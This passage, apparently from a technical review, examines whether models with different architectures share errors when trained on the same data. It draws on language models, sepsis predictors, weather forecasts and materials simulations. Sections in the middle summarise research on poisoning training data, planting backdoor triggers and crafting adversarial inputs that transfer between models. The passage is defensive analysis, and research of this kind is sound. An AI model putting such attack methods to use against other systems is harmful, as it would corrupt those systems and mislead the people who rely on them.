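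Only 0.3% of the comments were threats, so the lower correlations in that column fit the expectation that algorithms differ most on rare patterns. But the classifiers were also less accurate on threats, and lower accuracy by itself reduces the correlation between predictions. Combining all the classifiers raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.783 to only 0.791.

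### Language models trained on the same text

Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers have trained transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks on identical text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during training to study what determines the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on new tasks. Loss is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability.

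Data mattered much more than architecture. These are the average losses on test tasks for two models of about 420 million parameters, after training on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Training text | Mamba | Llama, a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Changing the architecture moved the average by at most 0.16, compared with up to 0.87 for changing the training text. Knowing a model's training data is therefore more useful than knowing its architecture for predicting how well it will do on a new task. But models with equal averages can make errors on entirely different questions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the models behave alike.

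In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and the modern recurrent network RWKV on the same passages in the same order, with six random seeds each. They recorded the probability each model gave to words that actually appeared in sentences. From early in training, the logarithms of these probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures.

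Since the loss on a word is minus this logarithm, the three architectures had high losses on nearly the same words. They may not have shared avoidable mistakes, because some words are unpredictable for any model, and this raises the correlation just as missing information did for house prices. After the earliest training steps, word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context explained at least half of the variation in the probabilities. The models were small and briefly trained.

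Right and wrong answers to individual questions are closer to what a safety case needs. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size, all trained on the Pile. The largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters each, attempted 200 obscure factual questions. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182.

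Chance alone predicts this almost total overlap. Pythia gave false answers to 187 of the 200 questions and Mamba to 195, so independent errors would have coincided on about 182 (187 × 195 / 200). The questions were too hard to show whether the models tend to fail together.

Sadi and colleagues also planted a false statement, such as the wrong capital of a country, in a short text and asked about it. Each model faced 666 such items. The published counts show how often Mamba avoided a falsehood that Pythia repeated:

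| Pythia and Mamba sizes | Pythia repeated | Mamba repeated | Share of Pythia's repeats that Mamba avoided | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 370M | 646 | 427 | 35% | 36% |
| 1B and 790M | 653 | 542 | 17% | 19% |
| 1.4B and 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 71% | 72% |
| 2.8B and 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 14% | 15% |

The overlap is again close to chance, but mainly because Pythia repeated nearly every falsehood, which leaves little room for any other result. Mamba would be a useful check on Pythia because it repeated fewer falsehoods, but Pythia avoided at most 2% of the falsehoods that Mamba repeated, so it would be almost useless as a check on Mamba. The benefit also varied from 14% to 71% with no clear trend in size, so an engineer could not have predicted it from the architectures alone.

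The results fit the idea that a compressed state loses detail. When the text grew from 9 lines to 31, the largest Mamba model's repetition rate fell from 94% to 76%, while Pythia's fell only from nearly 100% to 96%. Mamba was also least likely to repeat a statement from the middle of the longer text.

The same tendency is a weakness when the text is right. On facts it did not already know, the 370M Mamba model answered correctly from the longer text in 43 of 57 cases, and the 410M Pythia model did so in 68 of 70. The prompt also asked the models to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated a planted falsehood was following instructions, and whether that counts as an error depends on the application.

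Together with the state-tracking results, this suggests that transformers are weaker on long sequences of updates, while state-space models are weaker at exact recall from a text. Under Littlewood and Miller's formula, two methods can fail together less often than independence predicts only if they have opposite weaknesses like these. But nobody has measured both weaknesses in one application, where the inputs that are hard for both may still dominate.

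Studies of the models' internals also find differences of degree. *Towards Universality* (2024) found similar internal features in Pythia, Mamba and RWKV. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared which inputs are neighbours in the final layers of five models. In one set of tests, four transformers matched one another on 39% of neighbours on average, and Mamba matched them on 23%. Chance would give 0.6%. Similar internals make similar errors plausible, but the match rate does not give the probability that the models fail together.

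### Rivers and hospitals

Forecasting studies often compare sequence models on the same data but seldom count the errors the models share. In *Probing the limit of hydrologic predictability with the Transformer network*, Liu, Bian and Shen (2023) trained an LSTM and two transformers to predict river flow in 671 American basins. The LSTM and the better transformer scored almost the same (0.73 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect), and they underestimated the highest flows by 17.5% and 18.0%.

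Liu and colleagues infer that both models are close to the best the dataset allows. For example, the inputs give only a daily rainfall total, so no algorithm can distinguish a cloudburst from steady rain. Adding other weather datasets reduced the underestimate to 11.9% for the LSTM and 9.2% for the transformer, although on fewer basins. Better inputs therefore appear to have helped with floods more than changing the algorithm did. Even with equal averages, though, the two models may have missed different floods.

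The strongest evidence of shared failure comes from medicine. In *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, Reyna and Clifford (2020) analysed 70 algorithms from a competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hourly records of intensive-care patients. The algorithms ranged from simple regression to XGBoost and deep networks. All the teams had the same 40,336 public records from two hospital systems, but the organisers prohibited collaboration and disqualified teams whose entries looked too similar.

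The organisers tested the algorithms on new patients from those two systems and from a third that had supplied no training data. An algorithm that never raised an alarm would score 0. The winning algorithm scored 0.43 on each of the first two systems and −0.12 on the third, where the next four algorithms also scored below 0.

Reyna and Clifford measured similarity by dividing the number of hours in which two algorithms both predicted sepsis by the number in which at least one did. Similarity was especially high at the third hospital system, which they attribute to consistent errors by many of the methods. They conclude that the algorithms generalised poorly "in the same way". This limited what voting could correct, and agreement among the models would have been most misleading where they were least reliable.

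This result covers a wide range of algorithms from separate teams, but the similarity measure compares alarms, not errors, and ignores hours in which both algorithms wrongly raised no alarm. Reyna and Clifford also note that the third system's patients may have differed so much that no algorithm trained on the other two systems could have performed well there. Some algorithms did transfer to it, but they performed poorly overall.

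### The missing measurement

None of these studies counts how often a recurrent network and boosted trees miss the same events. Roy and colleagues counted the overlap between a transformer and XGBoost, but they used a table of bank customers rather than sequences. Most comparisons publish only a total for each model, which can mislead readers about how much the models' errors overlap.

*CoGate-LSTM* (2025), another study of toxic comments, reports that XGBoost missed 1,715 toxic comments and a support vector machine missed 418. The support vector machine must therefore have caught at least 1,297 of the comments XGBoost missed. The totals are consistent with XGBoost having caught none or nearly all of the 418 comments the support vector machine missed. XGBoost raised only 81 false alarms, compared with 1,598 for logistic regression. It may have missed more comments simply because it flagged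 comments less readily, and a lower threshold might have removed much of the difference.

Published comparisons of newer architectures are a weak substitute. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, warns that papers copy one another's results and use the same name for averages calculated in different ways.

A useful experiment would train two LSTMs and two boosted-tree models on the same records, with different random seeds, and set all four to the same false-alarm rate. Comparing how often mixed pairs and same-type pairs miss the same events would show how much changing the algorithm reduces shared misses beyond retraining with a new seed. Testing the trees on raw values and on hand-made features would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its inputs.

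The count should treat each event, rather than each time step, as one failure, because if both models miss a patient's sepsis for six hours, they have shared one failure. It should also list long gaps, sudden changes and values beyond the training range separately, since an average over mostly ordinary inputs could hide the cases where the algorithms are most likely to differ.

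## Mistakes, gaps and attacks that reach every model through the shared data

When one fault makes several redundant components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Most of the experiments so far used unaltered training data, so they could not show how much of the overlap in errors was due to faults in the data. Other researchers who deliberately corrupted training data found that a second algorithm can tolerate randomly wrong labels but often repeats mistakes that follow a pattern.

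### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose people label images of ten kinds and give 30% of the images a random wrong label. Among images of any one kind, 70% still have the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 3%. So an algorithm that averages over many similar examples will still find the right answer.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three algorithms on the same 8,000 MNIST digits with up to 20% of the labels replaced at random. At 20%, logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values, lost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy, a linear support vector machine lost 5.0, and a random forest lost only 0.8. On small pictures of clothing, the losses were 5.0, 6.0 and 0.2 points, in the same order.

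The forest therefore became a more useful check on logistic regression as the labels got worse. On digits with clean labels, the forest made so many fewer errors that it must have been right on at least 47% of the cases logistic regression got wrong. With 20% of the labels wrong, this minimum rose to 65%.

### Votes among networks trained on faulty data

In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues tested whether a vote among different neural networks withstands faults in the training data. They mislabelled, deleted or repeated random examples in three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of 39,209 images of 43 types of German traffic sign.

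For each collection they trained seven networks of different architectures, from two layers to 50, all on the same damaged data. The seven for digits and traffic signs included an LSTM. The damage affected between 10% and 80% of the examples (at most 50% for repetition), and the test images were undamaged. The table compares the accuracy of a majority vote with that of the best single network:

| Damage to 30% of the training data | MNIST: vote, best single | CIFAR-10: vote, best single | Traffic signs: vote, best single |
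|---|---|---|---|
| None, for comparison | 98.79%, 99.00% | 90.28%, 92.77% | 92.40%, 94.74% |
| Repeated examples | 98.75%, 98.96% | 86.93%, 84.57% | 92.02%, 93.21% |
| Deleted examples | 98.68%, 97.05% | 82.02%, 79.35% | 88.26%, 86.43% |
| Wrong labels | 97.62%, 95.29% | 79.93%, 72.69% | 91.61%, 89.02% |

With clean data, the vote was less accurate than the best network on all three collections. With 30% of the labels wrong, it made about a quarter to a half fewer errors than the best network. The comparison also favors the best network, because a team could not know in advance which network that would be. The networks that were most accurate on clean data were not always the most resilient to wrong labels, and the recurrent networks were generally the least resilient.

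Chan and colleagues prefer another measure, the share of previously correct answers that the damage turns into errors. This measure unfairly favours the vote, because they calculated it for each single network on the images that network had got right before the damage, but for the vote only on images that all seven had got right, which are easier. The accuracies in the table allow a fairer comparison.

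One traffic sign shows how the vote helped. With 30% of the labels wrong, one network took a 70 km/h sign for a right-hand bend, but four of the seven still read it correctly. With half of the labels wrong, four of the seven misread it, but their wrong answers all differed, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would still have gone off.

To measure how widely the networks' answers were spread, the researchers used the Shannon equitability index:

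H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

Here pᵢ is the share of networks that choose class i, and S is the number of classes. H is 0 when all the networks agree. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, H averaged 0.26 when the majority was right and 0.52 when the vote failed. The larger this difference, the better disagreement works as a warning.

The difference grew when the researchers went from three networks to five, but it grew less from five to seven. They interpreted this as diminishing returns from adding networks. Part of the slowdown has two simpler causes. The researchers added the networks in order of resilience, so the later ones were weaker, and the highest possible H for ten classes also rises by less each time, from 0.48 with three networks to 0.70 with five and 0.85 with seven. Neither H nor its rise measures accuracy directly.

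The experiment did not include a vote among seven copies of one architecture, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from using different architectures. *D-semble* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It compares trios of different architectures with trios of a single architecture, whose members either learned from different random samples of the data or came from different points in one training run.

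Mixed architectures usually did best, with some exceptions on chest X-rays and when half the labels were wrong. The comparison also favored them, because the researchers reported the best of 35 mixed trios but only the best of seven trios of each other type. Performance depended heavily on which architectures were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst mixed trios grew from 16 percentage points with 10% of the labels wrong to 47 points with 50% wrong.

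In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, Chan concludes that ensembles were the most effective of the techniques tested, although wrong models can still outvote right ones.

### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

The 2021 experiments spread their wrong labels evenly over all classes, but real mistakes are rarely spread evenly. People confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks. The D-semble paper estimated the pattern of mistakes in CIFAR-10 and scaled it up until 30% of all labels were wrong. After that, 32% of the cat images were still labeled "cat" and 31% were labeled "dog". If the same number of mistakes had been random, about 70% of the cat images would have kept their label.

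Any algorithm that learns these labels faithfully will choose between "cat" and "dog" almost at random. Once more than half of the examples of one class have the same wrong label, the better a model learns the labels, the more likely it is to get that class wrong. With ten equally common classes, this can happen to one class when just over 5% of the data is mislabelled. Random mistakes would have to affect 90% of the data before the right label stopped being the most common one.

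Chan and colleagues list published reports of wrong or missing labels in 70% of a driving dataset from the company Lyft and 33% of one from Udacity, and of wrong labels in 20% of a large chest X-ray collection. If the mistakes affect only a recognisable minority of examples, such as photographs from one town, a smoother algorithm may ignore them while a more flexible one learns them. If they affect most examples of a kind, only other labels or other information can help.

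Ordinary testing may also miss the problem. If the people who labelled the training data made the same mistake in the test set, two models that repeat it both count as right, and a model that gives the true answer counts as wrong. The measured error correlation then leaves out these shared failures.

### Situations missing from the data

Randomly deleting 30% of the examples, as in the 2021 experiments, leaves fewer examples of every situation but rarely removes a situation completely. A real gap is a situation the models never saw in training, and a different inductive bias can help there.

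Rosales and colleagues tested this on photographs overlaid with lines, a kind of damage absent from the training images. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 75.9% to 35.0%, and that of a standard vision transformer fell from 80.9% to 61.3%. The transformer must therefore have been right on at least 40% of the images that the ResNet-50 got wrong.

Much of this difference may come from the ResNet-50 being a weaker model in general. Four models were each about 83% accurate on clean photographs. On damaged ones, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 51.9% and the three transformers' to between 58.7% and 64.1%, so all four lost at least 19 percentage points. The published totals do not show how often two models failed on the same damaged photograph.

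No algorithm can give an answer that the training labels do not include. If a type of road sign is missing from the labels, every ordinary classifier must label it as some other type, so every model is wrong. The models may still give different wrong answers, and comparing them would then reveal a problem.

### Misleading cues

Training data can also contain a cue that predicts the label only by coincidence. Suppose a faulty camera took all the training photographs of stop signs and left a bright dot in one corner of each. No other photograph has the dot. The true cue is the sign's shape, but dirt and poor light make the measured shape match the label in only 90% of photographs.

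A decision tree looks for the question that best separates the classes. The dot separates them perfectly, so the tree asks about the dot and stops. Now take the simplest neural network, a single unit that computes

w₁ × dot + w₂ × shape

where each input is +1 if it indicates a stop sign and −1 if it does not, and a positive sum means "stop sign". Both weights start at zero. Each training step raises w₁ by more than w₂, because the dot always agrees with the label and the shape sometimes does not. When a working camera photographs a stop sign, the dot is missing and the sum is negative, whatever the shape. The tree and the network therefore both miss every stop sign, and comparing them reveals nothing.

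Now suppose the camera makes photographs of stop signs very slightly brighter instead. Each of the 784 pixels is 0.1 units brighter than average in photographs of stop signs and 0.1 units darker in photographs of other signs, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel predicts the label correctly only 54% of the time. Adding up all the pixels increases the difference from average to 78.4 units but the standard deviation of the noise to only 28, so the sum predicts the label correctly 99.7% of the time.

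A decision tree that can test only one input, either the shape or a single pixel, uses the shape. A network that adds up all the inputs learns to rely on the brightness. If a new camera reverses the difference in brightness, the best possible network for the old photographs is wrong on about 99% of the new ones, but the tree is still wrong on only 10%. Here the tree is an excellent check on the network, because each pixel carries too little of the misleading difference in brightness for the tree to use it.

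### Deliberately corrupted training data

An attacker who can change training data can plant a backdoor, a cue that works like the bright dot. Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square in a corner of some training images and gave them all the same wrong label. When they altered 5% of the digits, the forest gave that label to every marked test digit, the support vector machine to 99.6% and logistic regression to 98.6%.

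The published rates imply that all three models gave the planted answer on at least 95% of marked images in every condition, including those with pictures of clothing. A check that flags disagreement between the models would have flagged none of those images. Random label mistakes had hardly affected the forest, so resistance to one fault in the data is poor evidence of resistance to another.

Testing on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor either. Each model's accuracy on digits stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its original value, and the largest loss on clothing was 3.3 points.

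Attacks that only aim to lower a model's accuracy affect the algorithms more unevenly. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) added harmful training examples designed against simpler models such as logistic regression. Random forests withstood these quite well, and so did neural networks when the examples were designed against a simple linear model. The researchers suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd examples without changing their answers elsewhere.

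Recent models for tables show a similar pattern. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives results for XGBoost and TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, on about 49 datasets. One form of poisoned data lowered XGBoost's average score from 0.828 to 0.782 and TabPFN's from 0.854 to 0.828. The most damaging of the eight attacks lowered each model's average by about nine or ten percentage points. Using a very different algorithm did not protect against the worst attack, though these averages cannot show whether the two models failed on the same rows.

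### Altered inputs that fool more than one model

An attack can also change a model's input instead of its training data. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err, often so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly. If an alteration designed against one model also causes errors in another, it has transferred.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured how often images designed to fool one model also fooled others trained on the same 50,000 MNIST digits with different algorithms. They tested a deep neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and nearest neighbours, which labels a new digit by finding the most similar training digits. The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the images designed to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified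 87%.

The tree was the easiest to fool. It misread between 47% and 89% of the altered images, depending on which model they targeted, while the deep network misread between 1% and 38%. A vote among all five algorithms still failed on up to 44%. The low ends of these ranges warrant caution, because the alterations designed to fool the tree were about a tenth of the size of the others.

Splitting the training data between two models is a weak defence, because they can be open to the same attack even if they share no training images. Papernot and colleagues used each learning algorithm to train five models on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the alterations designed to fool one logistic regression also fooled another. For deep networks, the figure was at least 49%.

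### Why attacks transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with the gradient of a model's loss, which is the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest. Suppose that an attacker makes a small change of size ε in the worst direction for model A. If gA and gB are the two models' gradients, the loss of model B rises by approximately

ε × ‖gB‖ × cos(angle between gA and gB)

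An attack designed for model A therefore transfers well when model B is sensitive to small changes and the two models' gradients point in similar directions. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.3, the attack does about 30% as much damage to model B as one designed for it. Attacks also transfer better when model A's loss changes smoothly, because an attack on a model whose loss changes erratically tends to exploit quirks that other models lack.

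Attacks worked on decision trees even though trees have no useful gradient. One tree that Demontis and colleagues examined distinguished eights from nines by checking whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the answer. A change spread over the whole image will cross a threshold like this in most of a forest's trees. Forests were much more robust in a test on Android malware, where the attacker could change only a few features.

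Another explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a study by Ilyas and colleagues suggested that models are vulnerable because they learn patterns in the dataset that do predict the label but can be disrupted by tiny changes. If several algorithms learn the same fragile patterns, the same alteration will fool them all. The two explanations are compatible, since models that rely on the same patterns should have similar gradients.

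*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two networks give the same output for every input, the same altered inputs fool both, however differently the networks represent them internally. An attack on one network's internal representation usually fails on the other. Models can therefore back each other up against altered inputs only if they have learned different functions, and a different architecture does not guarantee that.

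### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on image models now transfer easily between architectures. In *TESSER* (2025), image alterations designed to fool vision transformers also fooled other transformers in 87% of attempts and convolutional networks in 74%. The rate fell to 54% for convolutional networks trained on altered images. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports nearly equal success rates of 85% on transformers and 84% on convolutional networks. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) found transfer to state-space models as well.

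The researchers designed these attacks to transfer, so the rates apply to a determined attacker rather than to ordinary use. Conversely, error correlation measured on ordinary inputs cannot be used to estimate this risk, because the attacker chooses the input.

Results for tables vary much more. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, altered records from three public datasets about credit, phishing websites and intensive-care patients. The table gives the share of positive cases that each model classified correctly before and after the alteration. VIME, TabNet and STG are all neural networks:

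| Data and attacked network | Attacked network | Random forest | XGBoost | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, VIME | 67.1% → 2.8% | 64.6% → 6.5% | 67.9% → 10.2% | 66.0% → 62.1% |
| Phishing, VIME | 92.5% → 47.1% | 95.9% → 80.5% | 97.4% → 72.9% | 93.3% → 81.3% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% → 5.5% | 49.3% → 11.9% | 80.4% → 67.4% | 77.6% → 77.0% |

On the credit data, VIME and the forest were both wrong on at least 90% of the altered positive cases. Because there were only two possible answers, they gave the same wrong answer on these cases, and comparing them would not have revealed the errors. STG was right on at least 61% of VIME's errors. STG, a neural network like VIME, was therefore a better check on VIME than the forest, which belongs to a different model family.

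The ranking also changed with the data. On the phishing data, the forest resisted the attack on VIME about as well as STG did. The algorithm families alone do not predict the result, so a team would have to test its own pair of models on its own data.

Disagreement between models is more likely to reveal an attack when there are many possible answers, because a second model may be fooled in a different way. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), transferred attacks made transformers give one particular wrong answer in only about 1% to 8% of cases on average. If the attacked model gives the attacker's chosen answer, the second model will therefore usually disagree, even if it is also wrong. This protection weakens if the attacker has access to both models and can look for an alteration that produces the same wrong answer in both.

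## Weather and materials models trained on one public dataset

In weather forecasting and materials science, rival teams have trained different networks on the same public data. Because these models are in real use, they can be used to check whether findings from controlled experiments hold in practice. But the teams also share methods and goals, so a bias common to their models can come from those as well as from the data.

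### Record-breaking weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. The models' designs vary. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes GraphCast as a graph neural network (which passes information between connected points), Pangu-Weather as a transformer, and FuXi as several transformers chained together.

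*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares all three with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It counts a value as a record if it goes beyond every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), reports 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020. One heatwave can set records in many neighbouring grid cells, so the number of separate events is much smaller.

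The networks were mostly more accurate than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time, by the widest margin in forecasts for the next few days. All three networks underestimated how hot, cold or windy the records were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, and its errors on cold records hardly grew with that margin.

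*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in ten AI models during two heatwaves and two cold spells. In five-day forecasts, each extra standard deviation of heat increased a model's underestimate by up to 0.28 standard deviations. For cold, the increase was between 0.34 and 0.56. AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, had almost no bias in the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest but one of the largest in the cold spells (0.44). The models usually erred in the same direction but by very different amounts, which depended more on how a team had trained its model than on the model's architecture.

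Zhang and colleagues also found that every pair of models forecast records at the same places and times more often than expected by chance. They conclude that the models tend to make errors on the same events. But accurate models' forecasts would also overlap, so the overlap cannot establish shared errors. The common direction of the models' bias is better evidence. If every model forecasts too low a temperature for a heat record, their average will also be too low.

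### The training objective as a second common cause

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the networks cannot forecast far beyond the most extreme values in their training data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, instead attribute much of the failure to the training objective. AI models that give a single forecast often learn to minimise squared error, which means forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 41°C and today's conditions lead to 38°C half the time and 42°C the other half. The average is 40°C, so a network that has learned this objective well will not forecast a new record, whatever its architecture.

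This also accounts for errors that grow with the margin. If temperatures and forecast errors follow bell curves, and the best squared-error forecast explains a share R² of the variation in temperature, then on average:

underestimate = (1 − R²) × (actual temperature − normal temperature)

Garg and colleagues found that the underestimate grows by up to 0.28 for each extra standard deviation of heat (R² = 0.72). A steadily growing error is therefore weak evidence of a limit set by the training data.

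Squared error does not fully explain why HRES did better, though. Suppose HRES forecasts one of the possible outcomes at random, 38°C half the time and 42°C the other half. It would then forecast the right number of records, but on days that reach 42°C its forecasts would still average 40°C, so its average underestimate would be as large as the network's. HRES's actual underestimate was smaller, so it probably had some other advantage, possibly its finer grid or the fact that Zhang and colleagues scored it against weather analyses from the same forecasting system.

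Wessel and colleagues tested AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one average. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, generates them by removing noise step by step. WeatherNext 2 trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a whole probability forecast is from the outcome. The comparison was with the ensemble version of the IFS, the physics-based system behind HRES, on heat records in 2022:

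| Forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the range | Improvement over the IFS on records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| IFS ensemble with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The last column uses the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities. Both AI models also forecast about as many heat records as occurred. They were trained on some newer analyses as well as ERA5, but a version of GenCast without that extra training also beat the IFS ensemble at forecasting records in 2020 when both were scored against ERA5 temperatures.

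The objective is part of the learning algorithm, so these results suggest that a new algorithm can greatly reduce a bias several architectures share, even when the historical data stay largely the same. Garg and colleagues also cite researchers who changed only GraphCast's objective and improved the finest detail it could represent from 1,250 km to 160 km.

All these comparisons depend on which temperatures are treated as true. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The version of GenCast that did well against ERA5 did worst of all the models against the operational analyses. Wessel and colleagues conclude that AI models inherit the biases of their training dataset, so a shared mistake can count as a correct answer when models are tested against that dataset.

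Weather stations give a more independent test, although both datasets use their readings. At 5,778 stations, 50–52% of heat records were above the AI models' range, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. The AI models still did better than the IFS, but they missed far more records than in the table. Some of these extra misses are unavoidable, because a forecast for a whole grid cell cannot match every thermometer in it.

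### How much error ten models share

Garg and colleagues also measured error correlation directly. They started their ten models from ERA5 data on 30 dates and compared the errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather. The models included graph networks, transformers and networks that represent the atmosphere as a sum of waves. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.51 after one day and 0.60 after seven.

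Averaging models is still useful when their errors are this correlated. If all ten models were equally accurate and the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.51, averaging two would reduce the mean squared error by about 24%, and averaging all ten would reduce it by about 44%. With independent errors, the reductions would be 50% and 90%.

The study does not show how much of this gain comes from architecture, because it includes no retrained copies of any model. It also does not show why the errors overlap. Garg and colleagues attribute the overlap mainly to the atmosphere's unpredictability, but the models also shared historical data and starting conditions and, in many cases, had similar training objectives. A physics-based model in the comparison would have helped separate these causes.

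For weather patterns smaller than about 800 km, models from the same architecture family had more similar amounts of error at each scale than models from different families. The comparison did not cover where those errors occurred.

### A physics-based check with the same ancestry

ECMWF forecasts the weather with both the IFS, a physics-based model that uses equations, and AIFS, a network that learned from examples. It has operated an ensemble version of AIFS alongside the IFS since July 2025, according to Kocsis and Baran (2026) in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. The IFS may not be a fully independent check on AIFS, because AIFS learned from ERA5, which an older version of the IFS helped to produce.

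*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ancestry matters. It combined the IFS, AIFS and MOGREPS-UK, a physics-based model developed separately by the British Met Office, to forecast temperatures at British weather stations. The CRPS of a blend, where lower is better, is the weighted average of the two models' scores minus a term that grows with the difference between their forecasts, much like the disagreement term in Jia and Wang's formula. Two days ahead, this term improved the score by about 12% for MOGREPS-UK with AIFS, 11% for MOGREPS-UK with the IFS, and 9% for the IFS with AIFS. The two ECMWF models differed least, although the IFS solves equations and AIFS is a neural network, while the IFS differed more from MOGREPS-UK, the other physics-based model.

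The gaps between these percentages are small, and ancestry is only one possible reason for them. Another is that MOGREPS-UK has a much finer grid than the other two. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a physics-based model is independent of a network just because it works differently. Most AI models also start each forecast from an analysis that a physics-based system produced, so a mistake in that analysis can cause errors in both models' forecasts.

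Blending MOGREPS-UK with AIFS still gave more accurate forecasts than either model alone at every lead time, and a blend of all three models was the most accurate overall. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports that adding AIFS to physics-based models helped even where AIFS alone was less accurate. These gains are averages, and none of these studies counts how often an AI model and a physics-based model miss the same extreme event, which the designer of an alarm would need to know.

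### Materials that seem too soft

Materials scientists use interatomic potentials to simulate how atoms move. A potential takes the positions of the atoms and predicts their total energy and the force on each one. Machine-learned potentials imitate density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method whose computing time rises with the cube of the number of electrons.

Deng, Choi and colleagues tested three of these models, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024). All three were trained on data from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations, but they used two different selections of it. They are all graph neural networks, so they differ less than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather do, but the largest has about 21 times as many parameters as the smallest.

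The three potentials made materials too soft by underestimating the forces that pull displaced atoms back into place. They also underestimated the energy needed to create a surface, remove an atom or move an ion through a crystal. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin to push the atoms out of their resting positions, then plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 means no systematic error. For each potential, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds, so at least 70% of the compounds were too soft in all three.

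Comparing the three potentials could show that their predicted forces differed in size, but it would give little indication that all three predictions were too low. The average errors for the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross were 0.30 electronvolts for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 for CHGNet and 0.49 for M3GNet, mostly in the same direction.

Deng and colleagues traced the softening to the choice of training examples. The Materials Project data mostly show atoms settling into stable positions, where forces are small, and include few high-energy arrangements. Consistent with this explanation, another potential, GNoME, was too soft when trained on M3GNet's data and less so when trained on 89 million structures. Model size also seems to matter, since the much larger MACE-MP-0 showed less softening than CHGNet when trained on the same data.

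Very little extra data reduced the bias in one compound. Deng and colleagues used a single high-energy arrangement of a lithium borate phosphate to fit one number, then multiplied all of CHGNet's forces by it. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström. Retraining the whole model with ten arrangements reduced the error to 0.125.

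Across the 1,000 compounds, however, the best single multiplier for each compound removed only about 15% of the average error. Softening was therefore a widespread bias but a small part of the total error, and the study does not report whether the potentials also have the remaining errors in common. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, no longer mentions correction with a single data point, but it still describes a considerable fraction of the errors as highly systematic, and therefore efficient to correct.

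### New data compared with a new architecture

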